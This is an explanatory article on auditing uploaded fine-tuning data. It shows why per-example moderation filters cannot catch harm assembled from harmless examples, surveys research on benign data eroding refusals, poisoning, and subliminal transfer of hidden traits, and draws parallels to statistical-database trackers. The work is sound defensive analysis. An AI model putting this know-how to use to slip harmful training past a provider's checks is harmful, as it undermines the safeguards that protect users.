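# Auditing fine-tuning data when individually harmless examples add up to harm

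## What is a fine-tuning service, and how does it check uploaded data?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller set of examples. A company such as OpenAI first trains a large language model on an enormous body of text, at great expense, to produce a general-purpose system. A customer may want that system to behave in a particular way, such as sorting insurance claims or writing in a law firm's house style. Several companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a file of examples of the behaviour, the company trains the model on them using its own computers, and the customer pays to use the result.

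A customer can put anything into that file, so providers screen it before they train on it. The usual screen checks the examples one at a time and rejects the file if too many are objectionable. It can therefore miss assembled harm, which comes from a set of examples that are each harmless alone. Whether such a screen could ever catch assembled harm depends on exactly what the screen computes.

### What goes in and what comes out

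In supervised fine-tuning, the most common form, each example pairs a prompt with the reply the customer wants from the model. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, calls for a text file with one example per line and at least ten lines. OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* sets the same minimum but recommends hundreds or thousands of examples, in files of under 512 megabytes.

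OpenAI's sample file has ten lines. Each line pairs a question about the weather in a different American city with a reply that is a correctly formatted call to a weather-lookup program. The customer hopes the model will learn the pattern these lines share and apply it to cities that aren't in the file.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The training program goes through the examples, usually several times, and at each step changes the weights slightly to make the desired reply more probable. Microsoft adjusts only a small part of the model, using low-rank adaptation, which makes the job faster and cheaper. The sample job in OpenAI's guide made ten passes over its file and finished in about fifteen minutes; larger jobs take hours.

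The provider keeps the tuned model on its own computers and gives the customer an identifier to include in each request. Because the provider hosts the model, it can continue its checks after training ends. Both companies also let customers fine-tune a tuned model again, so one model may carry the effects of several uploads.

According to OpenAI's *Model optimization*, fine-tuning lets a customer train on more examples than would fit into a single prompt, write shorter and cheaper prompts afterwards, and teach a small model to do a narrow job that would otherwise need a large one. OpenAI has also offered a kind of fine-tuning in which the customer supplies a better and a worse reply to each prompt, and another in which the customer supplies a grader that scores the model's own attempts.

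### Who sells it in December 2026

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for its GPT-3.5 model in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. It is now closing the service. Under its published timetable, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. OpenAI originally gave the remaining customers until January 6, 2027 to start new jobs, but has since moved that cutoff to December 15, 2026, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026). Tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which is due on January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions. OpenAI says its newer models reduce the need for fine-tuning, according to the software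 company Tessl.

Microsoft's service covers a wider range of models. In May 2026 it offered OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, the reasoning model o4-mini, and GPT-5 in a private trial. It also offered four open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download: Ministral-3B, Qwen-32B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Microsoft promised existing customers that they could keep training GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026. That guarantee has now expired, and tuned versions of the model are due to stop working on March 31, 2027.

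Google and Amazon have also sold fine-tuning through their cloud platforms, as have smaller companies that host open-weight models. Providers can't screen all fine-tuning, because anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it privately, without uploading any data. Everything below concerns fine-tuning that a provider runs for a customer.

### One job, three checks

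Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, and further training can weaken those refusals. When it launched the service, OpenAI said in *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* that it screens data to preserve the default model's safety features. Microsoft says it also wants to stop bad actors from adapting powerful models for malicious ends. OpenAI's reason covers accidents too, since a well-meaning customer might upload a file that damages the model's safety training.

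The first check happens before training begins. At the 2023 launch, OpenAI screened training data with its Moderation API, a free tool that developers also use to screen their own applications, and with a second moderator built on GPT-4. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the model behind the current public tool. The model takes a text or an image and returns an overall verdict of flagged or not flagged, plus a verdict and a score for each of 13 categories, such as hate, violence and instructions for illicit acts. Microsoft uses four broad categories: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, if the check finds content above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories were responsible and does not charge for the attempt.

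Ayala (2025), a customer who received a rejection at this step, posted the error message to Microsoft's help forum in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* ("RAI" is short for "responsible AI"). The message reported "violence (70)", followed by a heading for the line numbers of sample offending lines. The 70 looks like a count of flagged lines, and since the system can identify offending lines by number, it evidently checks each line separately.

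OpenAI's procedure is harder to reconstruct. A customer's post on its developer forum, *Fine-tuning blocked*, reproduces a message that cites "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", which suggests that OpenAI counts violations and tolerates a few. Yet the customer had already run the whole file through the public moderation model at a very strict setting, and no line was flagged. Another post, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, describes much the same experience and raises the possibility that OpenAI adds up a "cumulative risk across all samples". The simplest explanation is that the private moderator is stricter than the public one. But the rejection message also gives an alternative reason, that the file "attempts to create model outputs" that break the rules, which could mean a judgement on the file as a whole. The first customer says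 OpenAI has not explained what triggered the rejection. The parts of the check that OpenAI has described assess each example separately, but another part may assess them together.

If the file passes, the provider trains the model and then tests it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories for this test. They overlap with the moderation model's categories but also include others, such as propaganda and sensitive data. Each category has a pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many of the evaluated examples in one category fail. Microsoft holds a simulated conversation with the tuned model, measures how often its replies contain harmful content, and withholds the model if the rate is too high. Microsoft describes both the data check and the model test for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, but doesn't say what happens with the open-weight models on its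 list.

This test can catch harm that reading single lines would miss, because the trained model's behaviour reflects the combined effect of the examples. A file of innocuous lines that produced a violent chatbot should fail it. But the provider learns only how the model responds to the test prompts, in the categories it chose to grade, so a model that misbehaves only on some other subject will pass. Researchers have therefore begun to build auditing agents, AI systems that investigate a dataset and the model trained on it more freely.

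The last check runs while people use the model. Microsoft describes a filter that can screen prompts and outputs in real time for models it hosts for customers on demand. Filters for four categories of harm are on by default, but customers can get permission to change them. Ayala's organisation had this permission and wanted the same freedom with its training data, but Microsoft does not let customers change the thresholds of the evaluations around training.

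### What a per-example filter computes

Write an upload as a list of examples *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ. A per-example filter consists of a function *f* and a tolerance *t*. The function takes one example and returns 1 if it flags the example and 0 if it does not. The provider rejects the upload when

*f*(*x*₁) + *f*(*x*₂) + … + *f*(*x*ₙ) > *t*.

With *t* = 0, a single flagged line causes the file to be rejected, which is the rule Microsoft appears to describe. OpenAI's phrase "too many examples" implies a *t* above zero.

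*f* sees one example at a time, so its verdict on *x*₁ is the same whatever else the file contains. The sum only counts the examples in the file that are objectionable by themselves. Two files that each pass can fail when a customer merges them, because their counts add. But if no example is objectionable by itself, the sum is zero and the upload passes at every tolerance, however harmful the examples are in combination.

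A cleverer choice of *f* does not help in general either. Suppose two passwords have each been cut in half, one into *a* and *b* and the other into *c* and *d*. A good check would reject the uploads {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*}, because each reveals a password, and accept {*a*, *d*} and {*c*, *b*}, which reveal neither.

No per-example filter can reject both revealing uploads and accept both harmless ones. Rejecting both revealing uploads requires a count above *t* in each, so their counts must sum to more than 2*t*. Accepting both harmless uploads requires a count of at most *t* in each, so their counts must sum to at most 2*t*. But each pair of uploads contains the same four examples in total, so the two sums are equal and cannot meet both requirements.

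The argument does not depend on *f* returning only 0 or 1. The same contradiction appears if *f* returns a finely graded risk score and the service rejects any file whose scores add up to more than some total. So even the "cumulative risk" that the forum user suspected would not solve the problem if each example's risk is fixed without regard to the other examples in the file. The filter could flag every half-password, but it would then block both harmless uploads as well as both revealing ones.

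### Two kinds of error

That last option shows why one number cannot describe how good a check is. The detection rate is the share of harmful uploads that the check flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless uploads that it wrongly flags. Imagine a provider that receives 1,000 uploads, of which 20 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful uploads | 15 | 5 | 20 |
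| Harmless uploads | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The detection rate is 15/20, or 75%, and the false positive rate is 49/980, or 5%. Even at these rates, only 15 of the 64 flagged files were harmful, because harmless uploads are so much more numerous. The other 49 customers each lost a fine-tuning job even though their files were harmless. Ayala complained about this kind of error. The violent lines were needed to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, so removing them would have defeated the purpose.

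Raising the tolerance *t* makes the filter reject fewer harmless files but accept more harmful ones. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless example in a thousand, independently each time. With *t* = 0, it rejects about 63% of harmless 1,000-line files, because one false flag is enough to reject a file. With *t* = 5, it rejects about 0.06%. A provider with large files to screen therefore has good reason to tolerate a few flags, even though a tolerance of five lets through any file with five or fewer flagrantly harmful lines. The filter would still catch a crude attack. If 100 of the 1,000 lines are openly harmful and the filter recognises 60% of such lines, it will flag around 60, far above the tolerance.

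Readers cannot work out either rate for real services from published figures. OpenAI's guide and Microsoft's page on safety evaluation do not state the thresholds their services use. For its moderation model, OpenAI reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a classifier catches bad texts without flagging good ones across all possible cut-offs. The maximum is 1, and the model's scores range from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.637 for threatening harassment, with 0.747 for illicit advice. These scores come from tests on single texts in 2024, and nobody can convert them into a detection rate for uploads without knowing the tolerance and what harmful uploads look like.

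Suppose the same filter checks a harmful file of 1,000 lines, each of which, taken alone, is as innocent as the lines of an ordinary file. It again flags one line in a thousand, so its detection rate is 0.06% with *t* = 5 and 63% with *t* = 0, the same as its false positive rates. Changing the tolerance raises or lowers both rates together, so no setting makes the filter more likely to stop the harmful file than a harmless one.

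## How can examples that are each harmless add up to harm?

A harm measure *H* returns zero for a harmless set of examples and a positive number for a harmful one. An upload *S* contains assembled harm if *H*({*x*}) = 0 for every example *x* in *S*, but *H*(*S*) > 0.

The right measure for *H* depends on the danger. If the danger is a leaked secret, *H* could be how much a reader of the set learns about the secret. For fine-tuning, *H* should cover both the text itself and its effect in training, such as how many more harmful requests the tuned model answers than the original did. A single example may change a model very slightly, so in practice an *H* of zero has to mean "too little to matter".

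The halved password fits this definition only loosely, because anyone who holds half of it has less left to guess. Cryptographers can split a secret so that each part reveals nothing about it, which is a harder case.

### A secret in two shares

Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently invented secret sharing in 1979. In its smallest version, the secret *s* is one bit, which is 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a harmless one. The person hiding it flips a fair coin to get a random bit *r*. The first share is *r* and the second is *r* XOR *s*, which is 0 if *r* and *s* are equal and 1 if they differ.

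| Secret *s* | Coin flip *r* | First share | Second share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (harmless) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (harmless) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (harmful) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (harmful) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Anyone with both shares can read off the secret: if they differ, *s* is 1. A test of the pair is therefore always right.

A single share holds no information about *s*. The first share is a fair coin flip, made without regard to *s*. The second equals that flip when *s* is 0 and its opposite when *s* is 1, and the opposite of a fair coin flip is also a fair coin flip. So each share is 0 or 1 with equal chance, whatever *s* is. Any test *f* of one share must then flag it equally often in harmful and harmless uploads, which means its detection rate equals its false positive rate. Such a test does no better than guessing, even with more computing power.

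The provider can still do better than guessing, because its total count depends on both shares. Suppose *f* flags every 1 and the tolerance is zero. Both harmful pairs contain a 1, so the filter rejects them, but it also rejects the harmless pair (1, 1). Its detection rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 50%. But by the argument about the four half-passwords, no choice of *f* and tolerance classifies all four pairs correctly.

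Using more shares almost closes the loophole. The first *n* − 1 of the *n* shares are coin flips, and the last is whichever bit makes the XOR of all *n* equal *s*. (The XOR of several bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1.) Any *n* − 1 of these shares reveal nothing about *s*. If the missing share is the last one, the others are all coin flips. If the missing share is one of the coin flips, that unseen flip determines whether the last share is 0 or 1, so the last share looks random too.

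With ten shares, the zero-tolerance filter still catches every harmful upload, but it rejects 511 of every 512 harmless ones. With a better-chosen tolerance, the filter can reject harmful uploads at a rate about 25 percentage points higher than harmless ones. With 1,000 shares, the largest possible gap is about 2.5 points, and the filter has to flag half of all lines to reach it.

Checking small groups of examples fails for the same reason. If someone scatters five shares through a file of 1,000 lines, every group of four lines is uninformative, and there are more than eight trillion groups of five to try.

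### What the toy case leaves out

The proof doesn't show that real uploads look like this. The shares are designed to leak nothing, whereas ordinary text leaks hints. The harmless uploads in the toy case are also indistinguishable from the harmful ones, while real harmful files may differ in ways a filter could detect.

Two shares of a secret reveal it only to a reader who knows to compare them. A language model trained on two isolated bits would learn nothing from them. Harmless fine-tuning examples can add up to harm only if the training process itself combines them.

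Fine-tuning can teach a model hidden values even when each example shows only an XOR of them. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) gave several variables hidden values of 0 or 1, and each training example showed only whether the sum of some of the variables was odd or even. After fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 assigned an average probability of 80% to the correct value of each variable. But the fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples, while a person who knows how to combine them needs very few.

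Many real effects probably build up more simply, by addition. Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, represent a behaviour as a direction *v* and each example as a vector *ψ*ᵢ. The inner product ⟨*v*, *ψ*ᵢ⟩ measures how far the example pushes the model towards the behaviour, and training on the whole file pushes it roughly in proportion to the sum

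⟨*v*, *ψ*₁⟩ + ⟨*v*, *ψ*₂⟩ + … + ⟨*v*, *ψ*ₙ⟩.

If each push is 0.01 and the behaviour becomes noticeable at 5, then 500 examples are enough, though nobody would notice the effect of one. This account relies on an approximation of how models assign probabilities, so it is only a guide. Unlike in the toy case, each example here carries a trace, which a per-example score could detect if the provider knew which *v* to look for. Detecting it is difficult because ordinary data correlates weakly with many behaviours at once.

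### Pieces of knowledge that combine

Researchers have reported several different effects that can be grouped as assembled harm. In the simplest, a model infers a fact that no single example states. Treutlein and colleagues gave five real cities invented names, such as "City 50337", and trained GPT-3.5 on their distances and directions from known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No example identified the five cities. When asked afterwards to name them, the tuned models were right 56% of the time on average. They also picked out a typical local food in a multiple-choice question more often than chance.

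Another experiment used biased coins, with one flip in each example. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The probabilities that the fine-tuned models stated were not accurate, but they leaned in the right direction for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

The worry behind these experiments is that a developer might delete a dangerous fact from the training data but leave enough hints for the model to infer it. In 2024 the researchers thought this unlikely in realistic settings, because the models performed erratically and did worse as the hidden structure became more complex. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and today's models are far more capable than either. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extended the result to models that use facts from earlier training data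 to interpret examples of behaviour they see later.

People can also combine harmless pieces. Users of statistical databases did this with trackers in the 1970s, and anyone who splits a forbidden request into permitted parts does the same.

### A pattern that only the set shows

Sometimes the examples share a slant, with no secret fact involved. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers. The answers were dry, factually defensible and acceptable to moderation tools. The tuned model moved to the right on criminal justice, the environment and other subjects that the training data didn't cover. When the researchers asked open questions about its view of various social groups, 28% of its answers contained extreme content, compared with none of the original model's. Left-leaning answers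 to the same economics questions moved the model to the left, and in one case it became more open to political violence.

A reader could spot the slant in a single answer, but one right-leaning answer about tax is a legitimate opinion that a customer might have good reason to upload. Another file is a clearer case of harmless examples adding up to harm. It held 50 pieces of advice and marketing copy for food supplements. Research supported every claim, and every dose was within the range that studies had covered. The bias lay in what the examples emphasised. After tuning on this file, the model's tendency to push back against dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

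Training on deliberately balanced economics answers also moved the model somewhat to the right, so not all of the political shift came from the slant. A more conversational tone weakened the effect, but it also appeared in a multiple-choice version of the test that needed no AI judge. Scores on a standard arithmetic benchmark stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so an ordinary competence test would not have detected the shift.

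The pattern may also be one that no human reader would notice. Syla and Li describe an experiment in which a model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) found that training on subsets of real datasets can have similar effects, including making a model reply in a language that the examples never use.

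Looking at the whole set doesn't automatically reveal such a signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) detected some hidden animal preferences in how the data would change a model's weights, but concluded that the search would probably have missed them without prior knowledge of what to look for. The technique in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) recovers a written description of what a dataset teaches. The descriptions often named the hidden trait outright, but they also contained invented material, and one description of sycophancy digressed into carbohydrates.

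### Refusals lost by accident

The best-documented effect is that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the examples contain no hidden message or slant. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compared training on openly harmful data, on data that was harmful only by implication, and on popular datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. All three made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 more willing to answer harmful requests. The ordinary data did the least damage, but it is what honest customers upload. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, warned that detecting harmful training data would not be enough to protect a model.

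Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. The share of harmful requests the model complied with in a standard test rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

Those figures come from full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. With low-rank adaptation, which takes less compute and is the method Microsoft's service uses, 100 examples left Llama at 2.4%, below its starting point, and 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%. Full fine-tuning also lowered Llama's score on a broad test of knowledge from 69% to 55%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work attributed some of the loss of safety to aggressive training settings, so a customer who uses gentler settings may see less of that loss.

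*DataShield*, a defence paper by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), gives a second measurement, using low-rank adaptation throughout. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 Alpaca examples raised its rate of harmful answers on one test from 11% to 61.75%, while training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples raised it to 26.25%. The paper describes the effect as cumulative, and its results mostly support this. Across three models and two datasets, the larger training set led to a higher rate of harmful answers in five of the six combinations. The exception was Llama 3 trained on Alpaca, with a rate of 36.75% after 1,000 examples and 23.75% after 10,000.

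The exact percentages deserve some caution. *GradShield* (2026) cites earlier evidence that small choices in an evaluation can change measured safety a good deal. In the DataShield results, for example, the 1,000 random Alpaca examples that made Llama 3.1 look less safe on one test made it look slightly safer on another, where its rate fell from 7.9% to 5.2%.

Both teams examined the models' internal activity and found that the models could still recognise harmful requests after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that a tuned model still represented harmful and harmless prompts differently but had become more compliant in general. Guo and colleagues copied the original model's final-layer activity into the tuned model at the first word of the reply, which restored 97% of its preference for refusing over complying. Ten examples of refusals were enough to undo the damage from 100 ordinary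 examples. A provider could add such refusals to every fine-tuning job without finding out which lines in the customer's file caused the damage. Both teams tested only open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well their findings apply to the much larger models that companies sell.

### A few harmful examples among many

A file can also be harmful because someone has slipped a few plainly harmful examples in among thousands of good ones. This differs from assembled harm because at least one example has *H*({*x*}) > 0, so a per-example filter could detect it. If the filter misses it, the remedy is a better *f* or a lower tolerance.

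Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the effect of harmful samples depends largely on how many there are, whatever share of the data they make up. A provider would therefore be mistaken to accept any file with up to 1% of its lines flagged. That rule allows one bad line in a file of 100 but 500 in a file of 50,000, where the extra good lines do little to dilute them.

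### Harmless, or merely not flagged?

A sceptic could say that "harmless" in these studies only means that today's moderation tools did not flag the examples. Perhaps the examples were individually harmful, and a better filter would flag them.

Some benign examples appear to weaken a model's safety more than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What's in Your "Safe" Data?*, found that training on 100 selected benign examples could lead a model to answer more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on random ones. Because such examples get past toxicity detectors, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) proposes scoring each one by its risk to safety instead. Zhang and colleagues' risk score measures how far an example would shift the model towards compliance. When they removed the riskiest fifth of 10,000 Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1's rate of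 harmful answers after training was 32.5% instead of 61.75%.

So a better per-example filter can remove a good part of the accidental damage, as the additive picture predicts. But 32.5% is still about three times the original model's 11%, and the improvement required removing 2,000 ordinary examples that the customer presumably wanted. The remaining examples don't seem unusual, either. Guo and colleagues chose 100 examples whose training effect conflicted least with safety, and full fine-tuning on those still produced a rate of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. Ordinary moderation scores are a poor substitute for a better filter. In one DataShield experiment, the 1,000 examples that a moderation model rated safest did more damage than the 1,000 it rated most dangerous.

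The objection fails completely when no example is harmful on its own. The distance from Paris to Sydney is public information, and the result of a single coin flip is harmless. Davies, Winsor and colleagues showed in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (NeurIPS 2025) that people can also deliberately misuse fine-tuning with only samples that are benign and statistically likely. As with the half-passwords, flagging every such example would also block honest customers' files.

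## How did harmless database answers give away secrets?

Decades before anyone sold fine-tuning, governments and hospitals found that individually harmless pieces of information could add up to harm. They held personal records and wanted researchers to learn from them without learning about any one person. They usually used a statistical database, which gives out counts, sums and averages for groups but never an individual's record. A researcher could ask how many patients over 60 had diabetes, but not whether Mrs Jones had it.

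A total still depends on every number that went into it. By the late 1970s, researchers had shown that a user could combine a few permitted totals to work out a single record. Methods of preventing this are called inference control. The early ones closely resembled a per-example filter and failed for similar reasons.

### Who wanted the answers

In the 1960s the United States had plenty of records but no good way to use them together. Some of the complaints Hoffman (1969) lists are that many useful records were by-products of administration or regulation, that the agencies holding them were not equipped to supply statistics to others, and that agencies collected and coded their data in incompatible ways. A proposal to pool such records in a National Data Center alarmed people. Boing Boing's *Dangers of a giant national database* (2008) reprints part of a November 1967 *Atlantic* article in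 which Arthur Miller (not the playwright) warned that computers would erase any sharp line between statistical and intelligence systems.

*Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (Adam and Wortmann, 1989) describes government agencies, businesses and charities that all needed data about individuals for planning, including incomes, credit ratings and diseases. One hospital database might serve doctors, who could read everything in it, and outside researchers, who could see only statistics. Even the Census Bureau made mistakes. The paper quotes a 1971 account of a statistical list of 188 Illinois doctors that the Bureau reportedly gave to the American Medical Association in 1963. The list had more than two dozen categories, each subdivided by specialty and area, so a reader could identify individual doctors.

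Census bureaus could protect privacy by removing identifying details and releasing only a small sample. For the 1960 US census, the bureau released one record in every thousand on tape. But *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (Denning, 1980) points out that a small fixed sample of a small database is statistically worthless and soon out of date. By then, commercial database systems let users ask about any subgroup they could describe and get an exact answer at once. Their owners needed a rule for deciding which questions to answer.

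### A minimum group size

Some questions are plainly unsafe. Suppose a user knows that Mr X is a 42-year-old man who works for ABC. The user asks how many patients fit that description, and the answer is 1. The user then asks how many patients fit the description and have schizophrenia. The answer, 1 or 0, reveals whether Mr X has schizophrenia.

The natural remedy is to refuse questions about very small groups. Let *n* be the number of people in the database and *k* the smallest permitted group. Write count(*C*) for the number of people who fit a description *C*. The system answers a question about *C* only if

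*k* ≤ count(*C*) ≤ *n* − *k*.

The upper limit is needed because a seemingly harmless total over nearly everyone can reveal one person's data. A user who knows the total pay of all the staff, and the total for everyone except one employee, can subtract to find that employee's pay.

Unfortunately, subtraction works just as well between two groups of moderate size. For example, a firm might have ten staff and a minimum group size of three, so that the system answers questions only about groups of three to seven people. Five of the staff are engineers, including one woman. The system refuses questions about female engineers because there is only one. But it will give the total pay of all five engineers ($410,000) and of the four male engineers ($325,000), so the user can work out that the woman earns $85,000. The user can also confirm that she is the only one by asking how many people are in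 each group, which the system allows, and subtracting four from five.

A tracker is a set of permitted queries that combine in this way to answer a forbidden one. Jan Schlörer, of the University of Ulm, introduced the idea in the 1970s, and *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) extended it from counts to sums and other statistics. To build a tracker, the user splits what they know about the target into two parts, here "engineer" and "woman", so that the groups "engineer" and "engineer but not a woman" are both large enough to ask about.

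If no such split exists, the user can pad the target's group with unrelated people. To learn Mr X's diagnosis when the hospital has 200 female patients, the user asks how many patients are women (200), and then how many are either women or 42-year-old men at ABC (201). The extra person must be Mr X. Last, the user asks how many are either women, or 42-year-old men at ABC with schizophrenia. Every question covers at least 200 people, but if the last answer is 201, Mr X has schizophrenia, and if it is 200, he does not.

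The method works only if the user knows enough to single out the target. In one example from Denning and colleagues, the user knows only that an employee called Dodd is a woman in the computer science department, which has two women. The answers show that one of them earns $15,000, but not which one, so Dodd's pay stays secret.

### One padding group for every target

These trackers are made to measure, so a snooper needs a new one for each victim. Denning and colleagues showed that one padding group, *T*, will usually do for everyone in the database. They called it a general tracker. If *C* is a group too small to ask about, then

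count(*C*) = count(*C* or *T*) + count(*C* or not *T*) − *n*.

The formula works because the two counts on the right include everyone in *C* twice, once in each group, and everyone else once, since a person outside *C* is either in *T* or not in *T*. The two counts therefore add up to *n* plus the size of *C*. A user who doesn't know *n* can get it by adding count(*T*) and count(not *T*). The same formula works for sums, with the total over the whole database in place of *n*.

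The system has to answer all these questions, which puts a condition on the size of *T*:

2*k* ≤ count(*T*) ≤ *n* − 2*k*.

Adding *C* to *T* adds fewer than *k* people, so if *T* has at most *n* − 2*k* members, the combined group stays below the upper limit of *n* − *k*. The same must hold when *C* is added to the people outside *T*, so *T* must also have at least 2*k* members.

In the ten-person firm with a minimum group of two, *T* must have between four and six members, and the five engineers qualify. Suppose a user knows that exactly one member of staff is over 60 but not what job that person does. The user asks about four groups:

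| Group | People | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 5 | $410,000 |
| Not engineers | 5 | $290,000 |
| Over 60, or an engineer | 6 | $480,000 |
| Over 60, or not an engineer | 5 | $290,000 |

The first two rows give a staff of ten and a total payroll of $700,000. The count for "over 60" is 6 + 5 − 10 = 1, and that person's pay is $480,000 + $290,000 − $700,000 = $70,000. The user could reuse the same padding group to find the pay of the only Welsh speaker or the newest recruit, if the database recorded languages and start dates. If a group is forbidden because it is too large, the user applies the formula to everyone outside it and subtracts the result from the total.

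Raising the minimum to three does block the general tracker, because *T* would then need at least six members and at most four. A general tracker requires *k* to be no more than a quarter of *n*. But Denning and colleagues also found a version that uses two padding groups, one inside the other, and works as long as *k* is no more than a third of *n*. If six of the ten staff are men, the two groups could be the four male engineers and all six men. Beyond a third, they had no general method, though trackers aimed at one person usually still exist. A minimum that high also starts to make the database useless for everyone else. With *k* at five, the firm could publish figures only for groups of exactly five people.

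Finding a padding group is usually easy. Denning and colleagues proved that one must exist whenever *n* is at least 4*k* and the records fall into at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes. With a minimum group of two, five different job titles are enough. They also cite Schlörer's calculation that if the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99% of the groups a user could describe will work as general trackers, so a guess will probably succeed. Real categories are less even, and nobody had yet studied real databases thoroughly. Still, varied records make a database both more useful to statisticians and more likely to contain a tracker.

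### Limiting how far groups overlap

The five engineers and the four male engineers have four people in common, which is why subtracting their totals isolates the fifth. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, asked what happens if the system also refuses any query whose group shares more than *r* people with the group in an earlier query. To make the mathematics tractable, they assumed that every query asks for the sum over exactly *k* people, and that the user already knows *l* of the values. They proved that learning one more value takes at least

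1 + (*k* − (*l* + 1))/*r*

queries. The proof is a matter of counting. To isolate one person's value, the user has to cancel every other unknown value that enters the calculation, so each of those must appear in at least two queries. The first query brings in *k* people. Leaving out the target and the *l* people whose values the user knows, *k* − (*l* + 1) of them must turn up again later. No later query can contain more than *r* of them.

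The bound says that the rule slows a snooper down, and it does. But the number of queries can still be small. Go back to the ten staff, with groups of exactly three and an overlap of at most one. Call the pay of seven of them *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *f* and *g*. A user who wants *g* asks for five totals:

*a* + *b* + *c*
*d* + *e* + *f*
*a* + *d* + *g*
*b* + *e* + *g*
*c* + *f* + *g*

No two of these groups share more than one person. The first two totals add up to the pay of the first six people, and the last three add up to the same amount plus 3*g*, so the difference is 3*g*. The bound requires at least three queries here, and five are enough. For groups of *k* people, the same pattern takes 2*k* − 1 queries. A rule that compares queries two at a time misses this pattern, because no two of these totals reveal anyone's pay.

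Secrets are even easier to work out when groups can share two members, and the groups needn't look contrived. Dobkin and colleagues invented nine political donors and classified each by industry, party, region and how much favour the administration showed them. Each classification divides the donors into three groups of three, giving twelve totals of the sort a newspaper might print. No two groups share more than two donors, yet the twelve totals determine all nine donations exactly. If a reader already knows that the first donor gave $60,000, two totals are enough to expose another donation. The sugar industry gave $120,000 and the Northeast gave $90,000. The two groups share two donors, and the first donor is the Northeast donor outside the sugar industry. The sugar donor outside the Northeast therefore gave $30,000 more than the first donor, or $90,000.

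A more realistic example is a hospital with 1,000 patients, where each query covers a group of 100 and any two groups share at most ten patients. A user who knows nothing in advance needs at least 1 + 99/10 = 10.9 queries, so eleven. If the user already knows the values of nine patients, the bound falls to ten, and a construction by Dobkin and colleagues finds a tenth patient's value in 19 queries. Adam and Wortmann concluded that, for typical group sizes and overlaps, a lower bound of this kind does not hinder a snooper in practice.

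The bound implies that if the hospital also cut each user off after ten queries, no user without prior knowledge could work out anyone's value. A small enough database is safe even without a cut-off. If queries cover groups of 100 and any two groups overlap by at most one record, no series of queries can reveal a value when the database has fewer than 5,050 records. But users can pool their answers, so the hospital would have to apply the limits to all users together, as though they were one person.

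A snooper also has to know who is in each group. Adam and Wortmann note that users rarely know enough about the people in a database to choose groups as precisely as the five-query pattern requires. This lack of knowledge makes the elaborate attacks less likely in practice than in theory, but it gives little protection against simple trackers, which require only a few facts about one person.

The overlap rule restricts honest users the most. Suppose that half of the hospital's 1,000 patients are women, that groups may now contain from 100 to 900 people, and that a researcher asks for the average stay of the women and then of the men. Any further group must contain at least 100 people, but the overlap rule limits it to ten women and ten men, or 20 people in all. The researcher therefore can't ask anything else after two ordinary questions. If the size rule had allowed a first question about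 all 1,000 patients, the overlap rule would have blocked any second question.

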